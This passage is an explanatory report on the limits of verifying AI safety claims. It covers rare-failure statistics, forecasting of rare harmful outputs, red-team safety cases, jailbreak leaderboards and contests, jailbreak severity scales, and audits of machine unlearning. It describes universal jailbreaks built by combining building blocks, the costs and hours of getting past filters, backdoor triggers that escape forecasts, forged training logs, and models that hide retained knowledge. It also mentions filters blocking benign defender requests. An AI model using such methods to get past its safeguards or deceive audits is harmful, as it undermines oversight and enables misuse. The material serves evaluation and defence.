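People also cite experience: chatbots have been in wide use for years, and no catastrophe has followed. The same arithmetic applies. If catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. This falls to 5% when:

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

Three years without a catastrophe therefore bound the rate at about one a year.

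Heavy use does not lower the bound that three clean years put on the yearly rate of catastrophes. Suppose a chatbot handles a billion conversations a day, or about 1.1 trillion in three years, without a catastrophe. The rule of three then bounds the rate at about 3 catastrophes per trillion conversations. That is low for each conversation, but the chatbot has 365 billion conversations a year, so the bound is still one catastrophe a year. If the number of conversations doubles and the risk of each stays the same, the bound rises to two a year.

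Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what such a record implies about the future. They imagine an observer who starts with no idea how often a system fails and then watches it run without failure for a time $t_0$. For this observer, the probability that it will run for a further time $t$ without failure is:

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

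After three clean years, the observer should put the chance of another three at 50%, and the chance of a catastrophe in the next year at 25%. Everyone knows more about AI than this observer does, so these aren't sensible forecasts. But someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand must be getting most of their confidence from something other than the clean record, and it is reasonable to ask them what that is.

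Both calculations assume that the risk stays constant. But AI companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so much of the record comes from models that may have been unable to cause a catastrophe even without controls.

### Software for aircraft

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that exactly met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive. But an observer with no other information would have to watch the software run for a billion hours without failure before giving it a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

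In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). It would take about 1.1 million years with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000.

Both papers consider whether other evidence, such as a development method's good history, could fill the gap. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded on all $n$ previous projects, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds on the next is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. For a company that has produced ten safe models with the same method, that probability is 92%. This is far below what aircraft software needs, even if the eleventh model is as similar to the others as the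 formula assumes.

Developers could also extrapolate from their progress in fixing faults. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for an aircraft once they had removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

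Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical methods can't establish failure rates below about one in ten million hours for this kind of software, while Littlewood and Strigini think the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complain that even sympathetic readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. They stand by their main conclusion but note that faster computers have made it possible to simulate far more tests. The main doubt is then whether the test itself is sound. This applies well to AI models, since a developer can use software to write and grade huge numbers of prompts. If the grading software never recognises a certain kind of harmful answer, running more prompts won't show whether the model gives such answers.

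Civil aviation authorities responded by giving up on a numerical target for software errors in their certification guidelines. They asked for good development practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini consider insufficient. British nuclear authorities told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that had to be safer than that also needed separate safety mechanisms.

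### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, does the same calculation for self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had no higher death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

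A real fleet will have some deaths, and then the company needs many more miles. If its cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the company would need to drive them 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this. That would take the same fleet about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

Self-driving cars have since covered a comparable distance, mostly by carrying paying passengers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In an outside study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the American road-safety institute IIHS examined about 50 million of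 these miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock. Their 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, whereas Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference can be detected in fewer miles, and a 95% reduction is much easier to detect than a 20% one. Waymo also gathered its evidence after release.

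Like Waymo, AI developers can measure less severe failures that happen often enough to count, and release a model to a few users before releasing it to everyone. But they have no record for AI-assisted biological attacks like the police records of human driving that Waymo could compare its crashes with.

### Forecasting rare failures from common ones

The main counterargument is that testers can learn something from a model's near misses. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 will usually pass if testers make the request only once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each request's "elicitation probability", which is how likely it is to produce a harmful answer, even if it hasn't yet done so. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a model that receives more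 requests is likely to receive some with higher probabilities.

The forecast depends on a regularity in how that maximum grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$ it follows a power law, with constants $c$ and $k$ that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test:

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

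Suppose the worst request in 100 succeeds 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time. Then $-\ln Q$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, the worst request in 10,000 will succeed about 5% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 13% of the time. A tester could therefore predict a serious failure without having seen one.

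Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models from 2024. They had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small samples and compared these with the results from much larger ones. In the main experiment, they forecast how likely the worst request was to produce one particular harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, that share rose to 86%. But across all settings, the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The dangerous errors are forecasts that are too low, because they make a model look safer than it is. These occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

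A smaller experiment resembled real misuse more closely. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each request and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions, rather than for one exact sentence. The typical error was only a factor of about 1.5.

They also tried the method on models' own choices. They gave a model different standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, give the model more power. They then forecast the highest probability that the model would choose such an option, and were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when the model had preferred the acceptable option throughout the test, which is when a forecast matters most. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it acts freely.

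Kaur's limit on feasible tests doesn't rule this method out, because the limit applies to tests that record only whether each prompt led to harm. The forecasts use more information but need more assumptions. One is that the test requests come from the same population as the real ones, whereas attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. Another is that the power law continues to hold beyond the range of the test. Jones and colleagues checked it for samples up to about a thousand times as large as the test, and expect it to extend to billions of requests.

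Butler and Finelli had already objected to this kind of extrapolation. A statistical model that is accurate at moderate failure rates may be wrong at very low ones, and experiments at moderate rates can't reveal this. Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts with real results over part of the range, so they have a better case than the engineers who extrapolated from six bugs, but the objection still applies to the rest of the range.

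Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to take it seriously. An engineer can test a bridge with a heavier load than it will ever carry, because a bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. Software lacks this continuity and can fail on one unusual combination of inputs even if it works on similar ones. Elicitation probabilities restore some continuity to AI models, since many failures become gradually more likely from one request to the next. But if someone has secretly trained a model to misbehave only when it sees a certain phrase, even the worst requests may not reveal the fault unless they contain that phrase, and a forecast based on requests without it would miss the fault.

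## Can refusal training and filters be shown to stop misuse?

Refusal training and filters are meant to stop both people who simply ask for dangerous help and people who keep changing their requests until the model complies. A fixed list of requests can show how well the controls stop the first group, but testing them against the second requires a red team to stand in for those users.

### How the two controls work

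A language model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and its training determines how likely each continuation is. In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests and penalises it for complying, until refusals become far more likely. The developer also includes harmless requests on related subjects, so the model doesn't learn to refuse every question about viruses, for example. Nobody can list every harmful request in advance, so the control works only if the model also refuses requests unlike those in its training.

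A filter usually uses a classifier, a separate AI model trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless. It scores each text, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two classifiers. One checks each request before the model receives it. The other checks the request and the answer together, so it can stop a dangerous answer even if the request looked harmless.

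A developer must decide how cautious to make its filters. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The filters are meant to block the two most dangerous categories. They also block many requests in the next category, which Anthropic considers low-risk, and some benign requests. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more requests from people defending their own networks.

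### Refusals on a fixed list

Evaluators can measure how often a model refuses requests on a fixed list, provided someone has decided which ones it should refuse. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Four of the index's five parts are public tests. The fifth checks whether refusals hold up against common ways of getting around them, which stand in for real attackers.

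It can be difficult to decide which requests a model should refuse. In the summer of 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested leading models on 360 dangerous requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Half the requests were highly technical, and two experts rated each of these for whether it made scientific sense and whether it could have a legitimate purpose. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives than about the other subjects, because the same procedures can have industrial or educational uses. Where experts disagree, a model's refusal rate depends partly on whose labels the developer uses.

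The same project shows that a model's refusal rate can reveal little about its resistance to attack. In chemistry and explosives, every model refused almost every request when the testers asked plainly, so a buyer comparing refusal rates would have found the models nearly equal. But when the testers tried known ways of getting past the controls, two of the four flagship models failed hundreds of times and the other two never failed.

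### Five steps for an evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models itself, published *Principles for safeguard evaluation* in early 2025. It sets out five steps for developers who want to test controls against misuse. These are the principles in the Institute's full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*.

The developer first states what the controls must achieve, such as preventing people from using the model for malicious cyberattacks. It should also specify which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. Otherwise, when someone gets past the controls, the developer can say the controls were never meant to stop that kind of person.

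Second, the developer lists its controls. These may include refusal training, filters, measures that keep dangerous people from using the model at all, and measures that keep the other controls effective over time. Third, the developer gathers evidence, such as refusal rates on existing lists of requests and the results of red-team exercises or automated attacks. The Institute wants outside organisations to gather some of this evidence or to assess it.

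The fourth step is to plan for repeating the tests, because people keep finding new jailbreaks (ways past a model's controls). Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient and writes down why. The Institute sees value in letting outsiders criticise this justification and in publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

A developer that followed these steps would avoid many of the vague claims described in earlier sections. But the steps don't specify how much evidence is enough. If a red team needs 30 hours to defeat a filter, the developer still has to decide whether that would deter the people it is worried about.

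### From hours of attack to risk

Clymer and Weinbaum's paper, which has several co-authors from the Institute, offers a way to make that decision. It sets out a safety case for an imaginary developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm without controls. The threat model assumes a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on an attempt.

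Experts first write a set of requests that represents the help such a person would need. The developer then pays a red team to get the model to fulfil as many of them as possible. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as useful as the answer from a model without controls. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting past the controls. It combines these curves and extrapolates them to estimate how long an attacker would need to get any given number of requests fulfilled.

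If the developer applied its usual rules, red-teamers would constantly lose their accounts and the test would take much longer. So the developer leaves the accounts open, tells red-teamers when it would have closed one, and adds a time penalty to their recorded hours. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts after a ban. Experts then adjust the result to account for illegal methods, which a hired team can't use.

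The next step turns the attack cost into an estimate of risk. Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected harm per year as:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the expected number of attempts a year, and $D$ is the expected damage from each successful one. The function $f(t)$ describes how attackers vary in the time they are willing to spend on an attempt, and $p(t)$ is the probability that someone who spends time $t$ succeeds. The developer estimates $R$ for a world without its model and for a world with the model and its controls. The difference is the risk that the model adds, and the developer releases the model only if this is below a threshold chosen beforehand.

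In this calculation, a control affects risk by delaying attackers. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests a day and needs extra time $E(r)$ to get $r$ of them past the controls, then:

$$p_{\text{with control}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{without control}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

For example, someone who makes five requests a day needs 20 days to make 100 requests. If getting past the controls takes another 10 days, they have the same chance of success after 30 days as they would have had after 20 without the controls. The controls therefore prevent harm only if some attackers give up before they succeed.

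Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation and acknowledge that some are false. They think developers can still choose values that overstate the risk. One assumption is that the number of attempts each year is fixed. If a capable model encourages more people to try, a developer would have to allow for that in its estimate of $a$.

The imaginary developer keeps its red team working after release and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request. In their example, the risk took three months to rise above the threshold because attackers needed time to complete their projects. They say this argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

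The safety case makes it easier to see what a developer is relying on. Critics who doubt that the red team was as skilled as real attackers can dispute that assumption and recalculate the risk. But much of the case rests on expert judgement, including the choice of requests and the estimates of how many people attempt an attack. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters."

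### How patient are attackers?

The weakest link is $f(t)$, the patience of attackers. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours with an uncontrolled model and the control adds 30. To keep the example simple, suppose everyone who puts in the necessary hours succeeds and nobody else does. If patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $\mu$ hours, the share of would-be attackers who are willing to spend at least $t$ hours is $e^{-t/\mu}$. The risk with the control, as a fraction of the risk without it, is then:

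$$\frac{e^{-130/\mu}}{e^{-100/\mu}} = e^{-30/\mu}$$

The table shows the result for two values of $\mu$.

| Mean patience | Successful attackers per 1,000, without the control | Successful attackers per 1,000, with the control | Fall in risk | Extra hours needed to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 82 | 39 | 53% | 28 |
| 200 hours | 607 | 522 | 14% | 139 |

Attackers' patience could affect the reduction in risk more than a large error in the red team's figure would. If the control adds exactly 30 hours, as the red team found, it may cut the risk by half with impatient attackers but by only a seventh with patient ones. If it really added 60 hours, the risk would fall by 78% with impatient attackers but by only 26% with patient ones.

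The share of attackers the control stops also depends on how their giving-up times are distributed. It would stop all of them if each gave up after exactly 120 hours, but none if each gave up after 150 hours.

Nobody has measured how long people seeking to misuse a model will keep trying before they give up, so the safety case relies on expert estimates. A company can't learn this from its red team, because its members are paid by the hour and have a different reason to continue. Records of past plots are mostly about people who persisted, since those who lost interest early rarely came to anyone's attention.

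Clymer and colleagues point out that it may be obvious, even without the number, that controls would stop misuse if getting past them takes more time than the model saves. Suppose a project takes 150 hours without AI and 100 with an uncontrolled model. If getting past the controls adds 60 hours, an attacker would finish sooner without the model, however patient they are. A developer could estimate the time saved and the time added by hiring novices to do harmless tasks of similar difficulty. But this doesn't work if novices can't complete the project without the model, which is people's main worry about biological weapons.

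### How long real models hold out

Tests of real models show that the time needed to get past safeguards varies widely. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the AI Security Institute, reported that the testers had jailbroken every system they examined. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed for a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

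The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours is a large improvement in performance, but its effect on harm again depends on attackers' patience. If a real attacker were delayed by 7 hours, the risk in the example above would fall by 16% with a mean patience of 40 hours, and by 3% with a mean of 200. An untrained person might need much longer than the Institute's testers to find a jailbreak, but may need only minutes to copy a published one.

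More capable models weren't reliably harder to defeat. Davies found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and credited the improvements to the developers' work on controls.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a prominent example of that work, are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic described them in early 2025, after thousands of hours of red-teaming, and introduced them with Claude Opus 4 that May. In 2026 it described a more efficient successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. OpenAI introduced layered controls with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Timm and colleagues say both companies' current controls are imperfect but much more robust than earlier ones, and attribute the gain to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

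### A price for each model

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives the cost of an attack in dollars. Its testers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The testers tried 1,000 random combinations on each model and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

To save money, the testers first tried every combination on a few requests and continued only with the combinations that worked at least half the time. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one subject. This definition is looser than the one Clymer and colleagues use, but such a jailbreak would still be useful to someone who needs help with many steps of a project. The table gives the results for the newest model from each of the four companies.

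| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

About 6% of the random combinations worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. A company that reported only the random search could have made its model look more than ten times as resistant to an experienced attacker as it was.

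An average over several subjects can also hide changes in each. The expert's combinations produced 10 universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the number stayed about the same or rose. A developer could accurately cite the biology result alone even though the model as a whole remained easy to defeat.

The prices are calculated for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they compare the models' resistance but don't show what a criminal would pay. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct, so some of the successful jailbreaks may have produced instructions that don't work. They doubt that this would change the ranking, because the differences between the models are so large.

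### "Held against every attack we ran"

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack we ran". FAR.AI also found hundreds of jailbreaks in Grok and Gemini, which shows that its test can detect poor controls. The result supports the claim that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist common, publicly known kinds of attack better than Grok and Gemini do.

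They don't show that the test can detect a rarer fault in a well-defended model. By the rule of three from the previous section, if none of 1,000 random combinations succeeds, up to 0.3% of such combinations could still work. If the sample was representative of all 100 million, that could be as many as 300,000. The expert's 500 failed attempts are further evidence against easy jailbreaks, but one person chose them all.

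The grading also makes a zero less informative, because a jailbreak could work well and not appear in the results. FAR.AI checked its automated graders against human judgements of 600 answers. The graders rarely counted a failed attack as a success, but they missed 24% of successful attacks overall and 33% in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a biology jailbreak that worked on every request would score 67%, below the 75% needed to count. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, since the graders found universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3.

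Most importantly, the testers prepared their attacks in advance and left out methods that adjust to the model's responses, which would have cost too much to run on this scale. Adaptive attackers have defeated defences that had passed fixed tests, so neither model's clean result is much evidence that it would resist someone who keeps changing their approach.

An attacker would probably have to spend at least $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak by this kind of random search, if one exists. The true cost could be far higher. But the novice in Clymer and colleagues' threat model has up to $30,000, so the $14,000 figure alone doesn't show that the novice couldn't afford the search.

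The announcement says that the result is "not a certificate of safety". Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard, asking developers to use defences that other companies already have, so that no known or easily found attack of these kinds works reliably. A model that fails has weaknesses that its developer could have prevented with publicly described methods. Because a model that passes may still have other weaknesses, the standard is more useful for identifying poor controls than for certifying good ones.

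FAR.AI tested each company's complete system, so the result also doesn't show which control was responsible. Timm and colleagues have good reason to think that layered filters helped, since both of the strongest systems use them, but only the developer can easily check this by repeating the attacks with the filters switched off.

### People who adapt

Gray Swan, which runs public contests in breaking AI models, covers some of what the leaderboard leaves out. Participants can change their approach after each failure, and the company has paid them more than $1 million in prizes. It also uses their attacks in private tests of new models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported these results for three models released in November 2026.

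| Model | Chance that one attempt gets help with chemical weapons | Chance that one attempt gets help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In a contest that tested 24 models from 16 to 27 November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

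All of these models had a rate above zero, but a single success in Gray Swan's tests is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's. An attacker who gets one dangerous answer may be unable to get the next. A model could therefore do well on the leaderboard and still fail a few per cent of Gray Swan's attempts.

An attacker can overcome a low success rate by trying repeatedly. At a 2.9% success rate, 24 independent attempts would give an even chance of at least one success, and at 0.3% it would take 231. An attacker who learns from failures may need fewer attempts, but monitoring could lead the company to close the account before one succeeds.

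Contest participants are still a proxy for real attackers. They are probably better at getting past AI safeguards than most people who want to build a weapon, but they have less reason to spend months on one project.

### The attacker can choose another model

Both the leaderboard and Clymer and colleagues' calculation must account for competing models, because an attacker who meets a strong filter can try another company's product, as the *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* announcement warns. In the earlier example, a control that added 30 hours to an attack cut the risk by 53% when attackers had a mean patience of 40 hours. If an equally capable rival adds only one hour, and attackers know this, the total reduction in risk is about 2.5%.

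Such rivals may be easy to find. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, describe the controls of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro as brittle under attack. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of the model to write dangerous requests for their test. Anyone can download its weights and run it without an outside filter. According to Davies, models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to defeat than those companies kept on their own servers.

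A safety case also depends on what competitors release. Clymer and colleagues define a model's added risk as how much riskier the world is with it than without it. If rival models with weak controls already give attackers the same help, the added risk is small even if the model's own controls are poor. That may correctly describe one company's effect, but if every company reasoned this way, each could cite the others' weak controls as a reason not to improve its own. A regulator would also need to assess the companies' combined risk.

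### Grading the jailbreaks

A count of jailbreaks gives the same weight to a trick that produces textbook chemistry as to one that produces expert instructions for a weapon. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale to distinguish them. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to use. The scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

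Anthropic has published an early draft of a similar scale for cyberattacks. Assessors score four things: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. They add the scores to get a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get, it stays at level 0 whatever the other scores. Assessors can raise the final level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

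The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would be at level 0, even though the model's behaviour would be identical, because every security scanner detects the flaw and finding it would enable less harm.

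A scale like this brings red-team results closer to the outcome that matters. It would also let a developer make a more precise claim, such as that 1,000 hours of attacks produced no jailbreak above level 1. Outsiders could then dispute the level given to a particular jailbreak instead of arguing about whether the controls "work". But the scores are still judgements, and a developer that grades its own failures has a reason to be lenient.

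The scale also covers only reported jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so poor reporting leaves weaknesses in place. It also makes a record with no serious jailbreaks hard to interpret, because people may have found some and not reported them.

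## Can a model be shown to have unlearned something?

Researchers use "unlearning" for two goals. One is to remove the influence of particular training data, for example when a person withdraws permission to use their photographs. Much of the research on unlearning responds to the right to be forgotten in European data-protection law. The other goal is to remove a dangerous ability, such as helping with biological weapons, whatever data the model got it from.

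Removing the traces of particular training data doesn't ensure that a model loses the knowledge it contained, or the reverse. A developer could remove every trace of one paper on a virus, but the model may have learned the same facts from ten others. Conversely, a model that can no longer answer questions about the virus may still carry traces of all eleven papers.

### Two ways to remove data

In exact unlearning, the developer discards the model and trains a new one without the data to be forgotten. This is expensive, so some developers divide the data into parts, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' answers. To fulfill a deletion request, they then retrain only the model that used the data.

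In approximate unlearning, the developer edits the trained model to bring it close to what retraining would have produced. One method records how each batch of data changed the model's weights, and later subtracts the changes from batches that contained the unwanted data.

A developer who claims exact unlearning is making a claim about procedure, that they retrained the model without the data in question. Claims of approximate unlearning have usually relied on the result, that the edited parameters resemble those of a retrained model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that this resemblance can't prove anything was removed.

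### The same parameters from different data

Their argument depends on how training works. At each step, the developer takes a batch of $b$ examples, calculates for each one how the parameters should change to reduce the model's error, and applies the average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(w_t; x_i)$$

Here $w_t$ is the parameters before the step, $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\nabla L$ is the change that example $x_i$ contributes. The batch affects the model only through the average of these changes. Two large batches drawn from similar data have nearly the same average, just as two large random samples of people have nearly the same average height. A batch that includes someone's photograph can therefore change the model in almost the same way as a batch that doesn't.

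The same parameters can therefore arise with or without the photograph. If unlearning only means having parameters that training without the photograph could have produced, the developer may be able to claim success without changing the model. Under that definition, no inspection of the parameters could disprove the claim, because the developer could always reply that training on other data would have produced the same ones.

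Besides the final model, an inspector could ask for a training log that records the parameters and the batch at every step, then repeat some of the steps to check that they produce the recorded parameters. But the inspector has to tolerate small differences, since the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. Thudi and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this tolerance by submitting a log in which other batches replace those containing the photograph. In an experiment with a small model that recognises handwritten digits, they found replacement batches that reproduced a step to within about one part in a million, measured as a distance between parameters.

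"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that the only auditable claim a developer can make about unlearning is that it ran a particular procedure designed for outsiders to check.

### How rare are such coincidences?

Later work disputes how easily a developer could pass off a false log. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the results of a training step vary when it is faithfully repeated, because of hardware and software. The errors left by existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an inspector who set the tolerance at the level of this variation would catch them. They also report a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing methods can't produce an exact match. An inspector who has the original hardware and software can set the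 tolerance to zero.

A better forger might still succeed. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, therefore ask how much suitable replacement data exists at all. For a broad class of models, they prove that the share of possible data points that imitate a given one to within a tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks at least as fast as:

$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in a data point, such as the pixels in an image, and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d-r$ is 20, making the tolerance ten times stricter cuts the bound by a factor of ten billion. Someone drawing ordinary data at random would almost never find a match.

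A forger wouldn't draw data at random, though, and a rare data point may be easy to construct. Dixit and colleagues respond that constructed data would look unlike the real data, so an inspector could detect it with statistical tests. Ordinary data are difficult to use too, because Suliman and colleagues found that they leave errors that are too large. But neither result rules out every forgery. Suliman and colleagues only conjecture that finding an exact match with valid data is infeasible, and Thudi and colleagues had expected forgers and inspectors to keep improving in response to each other.

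These replies weaken the claim that training logs are worthless. They don't show that removal can be proved from the finished model alone, because in every one of them the inspector also has the log. They also don't solve the problem of duplicates. If two people supplied the same photograph and one withdraws it, a model honestly retrained on the remaining data will still have learned from that photograph.

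The claim "the developer retrained without this data" is therefore observable only if outsiders can check the log. Otherwise, they have to take the developer's word. Cryptographers are trying to replace the log with a proof that the developer followed the procedure, one that outsiders could check without seeing the private data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes such a system, designed to resist forgery. According to *ZK-APEX* (2025), however, earlier proofs of full retraining required too much computation to be practical and were still vulnerable to the kind of substitution Thudi and colleagues described.

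### Testing the method instead of the model

Some methods of approximate unlearning come with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how far any observation could distinguish the edited model from one trained without the data:

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{edited model})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{retrained model})} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

The middle term is a likelihood ratio. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the ratio can't exceed about 1.1, so no observation would be much evidence that the developer had edited the model instead of retraining it. If $\varepsilon$ is 50, the ratio can reach $5\times10^{21}$, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful.

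*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) introduces a way to test these guarantees. Researchers train a model on data that includes a random half of a set of batches, then apply the unlearning method. An auditor who sees only the resulting model guesses which batches it was trained on. If unlearning worked perfectly, the guesses would be right half the time. If they are right more often than that over many runs, $\varepsilon$ must be above a certain value.

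The auditor found only very small values for two methods with mathematical guarantees. For methods without guarantees, such as further training on the data the developer wants to keep, the values often exceeded 50 or 60. The test can refute a claim of unlearning but not confirm it, because a cleverer auditor might guess better. Confidence in the methods that passed therefore comes mainly from their proofs. Those proofs apply only if the developer used the method, which someone still has to check.

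An inspector who can't repeat the training can't reliably judge from a model's answers whether it has unlearned something. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built image-recognition systems that answered as if unlearning had taken place, although their internal processing of the images hadn't changed. Existing answer-based tests accepted about 97% of these fakes.

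Zhou and colleagues then compared each model's internal activity before and after the supposed unlearning, looking for changes that were larger for the images to be forgotten than for similar images the model was meant to keep. This check was right 98.9% of the time when the request covered a whole category of images and 94.9% when it covered individual ones, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes. These results are observable because Zhou and colleagues knew which models had undergone unlearning. The check detects whether a suitable change took place, but it doesn't establish that every trace of the data is gone. It also depends on the developer submitting the same model it offers to the public.

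### Why a wrong answer isn't enough

Developers who want to remove an ability from a model usually start with a test. If the model's score on four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology falls from 70% to 25%, which is what guessing would achieve, developers can observe that it has stopped giving the correct answers. But the model may still have the knowledge and have learned only not to express it.

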